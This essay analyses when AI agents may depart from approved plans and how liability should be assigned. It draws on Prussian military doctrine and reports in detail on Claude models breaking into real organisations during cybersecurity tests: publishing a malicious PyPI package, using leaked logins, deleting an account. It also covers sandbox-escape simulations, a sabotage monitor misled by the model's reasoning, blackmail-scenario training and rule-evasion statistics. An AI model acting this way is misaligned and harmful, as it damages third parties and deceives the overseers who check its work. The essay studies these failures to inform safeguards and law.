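Mirsky would begin with settings in which the machine and the people share all the same goals, the boundaries are clear and the designers keep ultimate control. That is a sensible way to start research, but a company can't assume that its executor shares all its goals. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit a machine's ability to disobey to get round its safeguards. In 2025 Mirsky thought disobedience at the two highest levels required more deliberation than existing technology could manage. By the following summer, models working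 alone for a day or more were crossing the limits of their tasks, though with little of the judgement Mirsky had in mind.

### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. The company found a fourth incident in August and published a much longer assessment of all four in September.

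Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were in bounds. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and no person took part. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking used in the released versions.

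Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It decided to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on outsiders, but then concluded that the internet around it was probably simulated and continued. More than a thousand actions later, it published the package. Fifteen outside computers installed it, all apparently run by security firms that check new software. One leaked login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

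In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models so often called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. It no longer accepts that explanation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run separately, without the history, they judged that 79 percent came from real systems, so the model could evidently tell a real system from a fake one. During the run, it had clearly recognized such evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

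The researchers also re-ran the model from earlier points in the transcript and changed what it saw. When they added stronger signs of a real internet just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, the share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. When they told it bluntly that the system was live on the public internet, it stopped uploading the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of re-runs it then looked for a simulated way to upload it.

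In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After some 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded user data and deleted an account, although it had identified the company as real. Asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75 percent of the time, usually on the grounds that it could reach the site from the exercise network. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that it had none. The same mistake, involving the same company, occurred in three other runs of the exercise.

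An unreleased research model was targeting a practice machine, which shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model went looking for the machine, reached the internet, and tested at length whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica, attacked neighbouring systems and got into one. It then recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped. It may have stopped by luck rather than good judgement, because when Anthropic re-ran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

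The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target, recognized that the task had become impossible, and used the command for giving up. The command failed because of another configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outsider's machine, changed settings on that machine, and read one person's private information.

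Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's assessments of its own models, but the company published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave the outside evaluator METR wide access for an independent investigation. The models' actions are well documented, but it is far less certain what they "believed", as the company's own change of mind shows. The configuration error also cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions even though the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

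### Why the models should have stopped

An officer may depart from an order to serve its purpose, but these models kept to the wording, which was to find the flag, after doing so no longer served the purpose. Anthropic wanted to know whether they could break into a practice computer, and breaking into an unrelated company could not show that. The people running the exercises would have ended the runs if they had known what was happening. The break-ins therefore fail Sonnenberger's test for departing from an order.

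The models were too literal and overstepped their task at the same time. Suppose the major has been ordered to hold a bridge, and a flood carries it away. If he then crosses the frontier and seizes a bridge in a neutral country, he follows the wording of his order but does something the colonel had no power to authorize.

Mythos 5 had written that attacking real outsiders would be wrong, so the attack depended on the assumption that the outsiders were not real. The models did not argue that a higher purpose justified attacking real ones. In one exchange that the researchers inserted into the transcript, the model put the chance of a real target at 5 percent. At those odds, the threshold for overrides would allow the attack only if a mistake did less than 19 times as much harm as success did good, and success meant finding a flag in an exercise. When asked why it was proceeding, the model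 lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent and continued. In 56 percent of such exchanges it withdrew its doubt altogether, and in 7 percent it stopped or did less.

Anthropic suspects that the models kept going partly because they had already started. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of re-runs when a reminder about the limits of the exercise came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. So a warning at the start of a long plan is a poor substitute for a checkpoint just before the dangerous step.

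The lack of a way to quit also mattered. In one set of re-runs, the researchers told the unreleased model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to withdraw, as Saldern did, but a broken command prevented it from leaving the task. A working exit might well have prevented the break-in, but the lack of one does not excuse it, since the model could have done nothing until its run expired.

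### Tests of doing too much and of stopping too late

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to see what other models would do. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lies outside the stated limits. In another, the model has an ordinary coding job that it can't finish without trying to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model overstepped.

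| Claude model | Severely harmful act in capture-the-flag test | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Severely harmful acts included faking an identity, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system. A manager who had seen only the sandbox results would have trusted the model too much.

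A third simulation copied parts of an attack in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. None of the eight models in the table repeated the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in ways that encourage cheating did so in 38 percent of runs.

The percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. In every capture-the-flag run with severe simulated harm, the model's reasoning also correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, so nobody was hurt. The results are still concerning because Mythos 5 used the same reasoning on the real internet.

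Anthropic published much less about the opposite error, in which an executor completes an approved step that no longer serves its purpose. None of the simulations resembles the server example, where following the plan does the damage. The closest evidence comes from an automated classifier that checked training episodes for cases where a model recognized a constraint and argued its way around it. The classifier flagged about 2 to 4 percent of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. Among the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, 42 percent involved reasoning that the tests would not check something, and 13 percent involved a loophole in the wording of the rules. In another 19 percent, the model invented an excuse to give up. Training a model only to be more persistent, or only to be less persistent, would therefore make one of these faults worse.

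Anthropic faced this difficulty when it trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first had some training on respecting boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second left this training out and also penalized unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and weak evidence suggested that the boundary training made the model lazy. It now considers leaving the training out a mistake. In a later experiment, the company scored models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. A version with more boundary training averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

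Because Anthropic made both changes at once, nobody can say how much the penalty on questions contributed. It could easily have had some effect, because an executor that takes that penalty into account will ask less often. The manager may like getting fewer calls until a weekend when the executor should have called her and didn't.

### Training with reasons

Researchers at Anthropic had already found that practice on the right cases is not enough (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* used fictional dilemmas in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

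They first trained it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, all showing a model that resists the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15 percent. When they used examples in which the model also explains its values while doing the right thing, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1 percent.

The most efficient training material bore little resemblance to the test. A person faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. This material worked as well as the largest set of direct examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the answers mattered, because the rate rose to 19 percent when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

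Training directly on cases like the test also made the test less useful as a warning, because it improved the score on those cases without reducing misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

This partly supports the Prussian idea that a subordinate who understands the reasons will cope better with a new situation, but the reasons in this training were mostly reasons for restraint. The researchers produced the best of the direct examples by telling a model to argue openly against rules it found unjust while "ultimately defaulting to humans to make the final decision". They showed that reasons can teach a model to turn down a bad means to its goal, but they did not test whether reasons help it recognize that an approved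 plan has failed or choose a better one.

The experiments used smaller Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also don't expect the methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model released since Opus 4.5, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The methods may have improved both models, but both still attacked strangers' systems.

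### Rare overrides with high stakes

For its July report, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. If a tester watches a model behave well in 150 runs, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that it fails in less than about 2 percent of such runs. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 23,500, the tester would need about 70,000 runs without a failure, and those runs would have to resemble the real ones.

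Testers avoid some of this work by creating situations in which a model is likely to fail. They learn how the model behaves in those situations, but not how often they will arise. Anthropic doesn't know how often its models meet an impossible task with unclear limits in ordinary use, so nobody can use the 82 percent for Mythos 5 as a forecast.

Comparisons within an experiment are more dependable, because the automated grader's mistakes are likely to affect both conditions being compared. The re-runs with reminders are good evidence about where to put a checkpoint, and the re-runs with a working exit are good evidence for providing one. A company can act on these results without knowing how rare the underlying failure is.

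None of this shows how often an executor would be right to override. To learn that, testers would need many cases in which a model has a good reason to break an approved plan and can't reach anyone, mixed with cases in which the person who approved the plan had a sound reason unknown to the model. They would have to count both the times it wrongly kept to the plan and the times it wrongly broke it. Anthropic's tests contain only the second kind of mistake, because overstepping was always wrong in them. A model might also recognize a test and behave better in it than in real use.

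Real incidents don't have that last problem, but somebody has to notice them. Anthropic ran its records of the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers gave it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent.

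## Who answers when an AI system overrides a plan

A Prussian officer who departed from an order could lose his rank, his honour or his life if he was wrong. That risk made it safer for the army to let him use his own judgement. An AI executor has no rank or honour, and its developer can delete one copy and start another. One can argue that the permission to depart from orders should not carry over to machines, because the danger to the officer made it tolerable.

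Suppose a major gains 1 if he departs from an order and is right, loses 9 if he is wrong, and neither gains nor loses by obeying. If his chance of being right is p, departing is worth p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9, on average. A self-interested major will therefore depart only if he is at least 90 percent sure. At 95 percent he expects to gain 0.5, and at 80 percent he expects to lose 1. Without the penalty, departing is worth p, so he expects to gain from it whenever he has any chance of being right. A major with a one in ten chance would leave the bridge in the hope of a medal, and nine times out of ten his colonel would have to deal with the failure.

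The penalty gives the major a reason to care about the colonel's losses only if the army sets it well. Under the 1906 regulations, inaction was a more serious fault than a wrong choice. If a court also took 9 from a major who stayed when he should have left, staying would be worth −9p on average, and he would leave whenever the chance that he should was above 47 percent. Prussian penalties also varied with an officer's birth and his king's needs, so the real threshold was seldom as clear as 90 percent.

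The officer's superior could also infer that he was probably confident in his decision, because he was staking his career on it. An AI system that reports 95 percent confidence loses nothing if the figure is wrong, so its manager has to rely on its record.

### Setting the threshold without a penalty

A developer can reply that an executor doesn't need to fear anything. The developer can write a rule that forbids overrides below 90 percent confidence, or train the model by scoring each correct override at 1 and each wrong one at −9. Training then favours the behaviour that a penalty would encourage in a self-interested officer. It could work better than a penalty, since an executor has no medal to win and can't hope to be pardoned as a favourite.

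This reply assumes that the executor's confidence is accurate. An overconfident executor can follow the rule every time and still do more harm than good. A developer who knows how overconfident the executor is can correct for this, but only with a record of similar cases. An executor may also adjust its estimate to suit what it is already doing, as Claude Mythos 5 did when researchers asked why it was still attacking a system that might be real.

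Training has to be reliable too. Whoever scores the overrides must know what the manager would have wanted, or the model will learn to satisfy the scorer rather than the manager. And a model that keeps to the threshold in training may not do so in an unfamiliar emergency.

Giving an AI executor something to lose, perhaps by training it to value its own survival, seems a bad idea because fear of deletion would give it a reason to hide its mistakes. Even General Finck, who had only his king's temper to fear, sent a reassuring letter the day before he lost his corps.

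### The responsibility gap

Suppose the executor in the server example leaves the old server running to save the invoices, and criminals use the security hole to steal customers' records. The manager, who had approved a shutdown, and the developer, who had tested the model carefully but never considered this situation, can each say that the decision was not theirs.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine can learn, neither its maker nor its operator may have enough control to deserve the blame for what it does. People usually blame one of them because one of them could control the machine, but a machine that learns may act on rules that nobody wrote or can predict.

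Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, the commander did not choose this one, and the machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Sparrow thought war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for such deaths, so armies should not use these weapons.

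Critics doubt that blame requires so much control. A man who lets a lion loose in a market is to blame for the injuries even though he could not predict whom it would bite. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), propose that a person of sufficient standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. Kottwitz wanted a similar commitment from the Prince of Homburg before he would join the charge. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that people's ordinary ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to handle such cases.

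The lion example works well against a careless developer, because after the break-ins of 2026 no developer can claim to be surprised that a capable model may attack the wrong company. It works less well when the developer and the manager both took sensible precautions and the executor failed anyway. The law can still make the developer or the manager pay, but blaming either would be unfair. Champagne and Tonkens's volunteer would not change that, because the volunteer would be accepting blame for a decision without having made it.

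Criminal liability may also be hard to establish. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports Senate subcommittee testimony by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University. Ohm saw a place for criminal law but warned that prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard written for people. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers against its developer's wishes, it may be impossible to find a person who intended the crime.

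### Reports and logs

Putting an officer on trial could deter others, remove a man who judged badly, establish the facts and sometimes recover money. No single measure does all of this for an AI system carrying out a plan.

Reports and logs can replace the fact-finding part of a trial. The manager could require the executor to report every override to her at once, with its reason, as the 1906 regulations required of officers. She might then still be able to reverse it. At the same hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, recommended preserving models' written reasoning. This would help investigators, but the log should also record what the executor did, because Mythos 5's reasoning misled an automated monitor that did much better with the actions alone.

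If a developer keeps the model and the records, investigators can re-run an AI system's override many times to see what the system usually does, as Anthropic did with the break-ins. General Zieten's court could not do this with Finck's decision at Maxen. Re-running the override lets investigators judge the decision with much less regard to how it turned out. Deleting the model as a punishment would destroy this evidence.

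Some reporting is already compulsory in the United States, but only for developers of the most advanced models and only for serious incidents. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes three state frameworks that require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and cap total liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million. California passed its own frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. On 9 October 2026, a White House task force also told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). The task force did not specify the consequences of reporting late, so a company can't easily tell how much it risks by keeping quiet.

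### Liability for developers and users

Liability can replace two functions of punishment, because it compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. A company that earns 1 from each correct override and pays 9 for each wrong one will want its executors to override only when they are at least 90 percent sure. This is the same calculation the major faced, but for people who can lose something. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators made the same case for liability.

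The incentive weakens if victims often fail to collect. If they recover their losses in only one case out of three, the company expects to pay 3 for each wrong override, and its threshold falls to 75 percent. A cap on liability has a similar effect. If an override could earn a company $1 million or do $300 million of harm, a careful company would want to be more than 99.6 percent sure before overriding. With liability capped at $3 million, it would need to be only 75 percent sure.

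American law does not clearly settle who pays when an AI system causes harm. Eastland reports that courts have set few precedents on who owes damages for a rogue agent, or on how careful developers must be. Both the developer and the user shape what a model does, so each can blame the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Ohm thought that state tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, could adapt, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, under which a victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

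Members of Congress have proposed several rules. One proposal is the AI LEAD Act (text at congress.wiki). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan drafted an AI liability proposal (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The strongest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service).

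| Proposal | Who would be liable, and for what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, for a defective design when a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk | Introduced in the Senate |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Developers for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties for hacking | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers, whom third parties could sue more easily | Draft, October 2026 |
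| SAFE AI Act | Developers, for unintended actions their models take against third parties | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, the customers whose records the criminals stole would have to show that the developer designed the executor recklessly or the manager's company deployed it recklessly. Under the AI LEAD Act, they could instead argue that a reasonable alternative design would have made the executor ask before postponing a security step.

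Under the SAFE AI Act, the customers would not have to argue about recklessness, but the Act's rule fits a break-in better than this override. An executor that hacks a stranger has clearly acted against a third party. The executor in the server example changed the timing of a step on its own company's server, and the customers lost their data because of what criminals did next. A court might or might not call that an action against the customers. The manager's company is not a third party, so if the override had only lost the company money, the company would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

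The SAFE AI Act is also some way from becoming law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the only bipartisan bill of the three main proposals on frontier AI, with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Europe's proposed AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, who argues for a new European approach. The recent incidents have also raised the problem of harm a model does during testing, before anyone has bought it.

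Liability may be hardest to apply in armies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that legal protections written for traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail, even for risks the companies should have anticipated.

Putting all the liability on developers would give users little reason to be careful, though it would be simple. The developer decides how the model is trained and tested, while the manager decides which systems it can reach and where the checkpoints are. If she removes a checkpoint to avoid a phone call, her company should bear some of the cost. Hawley and Murphy's division between design and deployment suits this better, although recklessness is hard for a victim to prove.

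### Withdrawing permission and retraining

A manager who no longer trusts an AI system can take away its power to change the plan and let it continue with routine work. This takes the place of removing an officer from command, and it is easier because the system doesn't need a dignified new post, as General Steinmetz did when he was sent to Posen. But copies of a model may share the same fault, so the manager should withdraw this power from every copy. At the national level, the SAFE AI Act would let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency. This authority would apply to a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

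Retraining may improve the executor's judgement, which withdrawing permission does not, so it takes the place of the lesson an officer was supposed to learn from punishment. A developer can pass a successful correction on to every copy of the model, whereas the Prussian army had largely forgotten its inquiries of 1806 within a century. But if the developer trains the model only on cases like the one that went wrong, the correction may not carry over to other kinds of cases, as Kutasov and colleagues found. Retraining also does not help the customers already affected, and it costs the developer much less than a large damages award would.

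### Approval before an irreversible step

Requiring prior approval replaces deterrence because it prevents the rash act. If the executor cannot erase the old server's records without the manager's agreement, the threat of punishment isn't needed to stop it. Approval also narrows the responsibility gap, because a person has made the decision and can explain it.

This works only if she really makes the decision. If she has got used to approving requests without reading them, the log will show her name next to decisions she never considered. A court should then ask who designed the arrangement. For nights when she doesn't answer, the company can agree beforehand on a reversible step for the executor to take until she does.

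Congress is considering Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That could keep a dangerous model off the market, but a manager would still have to decide whether to let an approved model change her plan.

### Designing agents to obey the law

A lawmaker could also address the executor's conduct directly. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before governments entrust agents with public power, they should verify that the agents obey the law, even when someone instructs them not to.

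Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an AI agent could be held to legal duties without being a legal person or acquiring a person's full rights. Courts could then judge the agent's conduct against those duties even when they cannot punish it. But Hernandez Delgado also argues that a trained model is not a deterministic program, so a developer cannot simply install the law in it and expect it to comply.

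The proposal is most useful for the kind of order that Germany's Soldiers Act forbids a soldier to carry out. An agent doesn't need to work out what its manager secretly wants before refusing to forge invoices. But leaving the old server on until Monday and shutting it down may both be lawful, so an agent that obeyed every law could still be wrong to override the plan.

Law-following AI remains a research proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step". More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and in May 2026 the organizers published the discussions in LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

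### Should the executor be a legal person?

A more radical answer is to let victims sue the AI system itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good the damage they caused. No legal system has done this. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, AI systems are objects of the law, without rights or duties of their own.

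Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed legal personhood for AI systems in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They feared that people would use artificial persons to escape liability. A developer could blame the AI system, and the victims would win a judgment against something with no money. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that personhood depends above all on the ability to enforce meaningful consequences. Corporations are also legal persons, but there are ultimately identifiable people behind them.

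Supporters can use the same comparison, since a corporation can own property, buy insurance and pay damages even though it doesn't feel shame. An executor with its own insured fund could compensate customers without a long dispute over whether the developer or the manager was at fault. The lawyer Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that existing company statutes let an algorithm direct a company, so something close to personhood may be possible without a new law.

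The case for legal personhood is strongest when no human is close enough to the AI's decision to answer for it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who hires a team of AI agents, gives them initial instructions and lets them run a company without oversight. An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. But *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents under the common law, so a court may find it hard to hold the founder liable in the same way.

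Lawmakers could handle that case more simply by making anyone who deploys such agents liable for them, as an employer is for employees, and by requiring insurance. Victims could claim from the same fund, and the founder would still have something to lose. A fund in the executor's own name would add very little, because losing the money would not make the executor more careful unless someone had already trained it to be.
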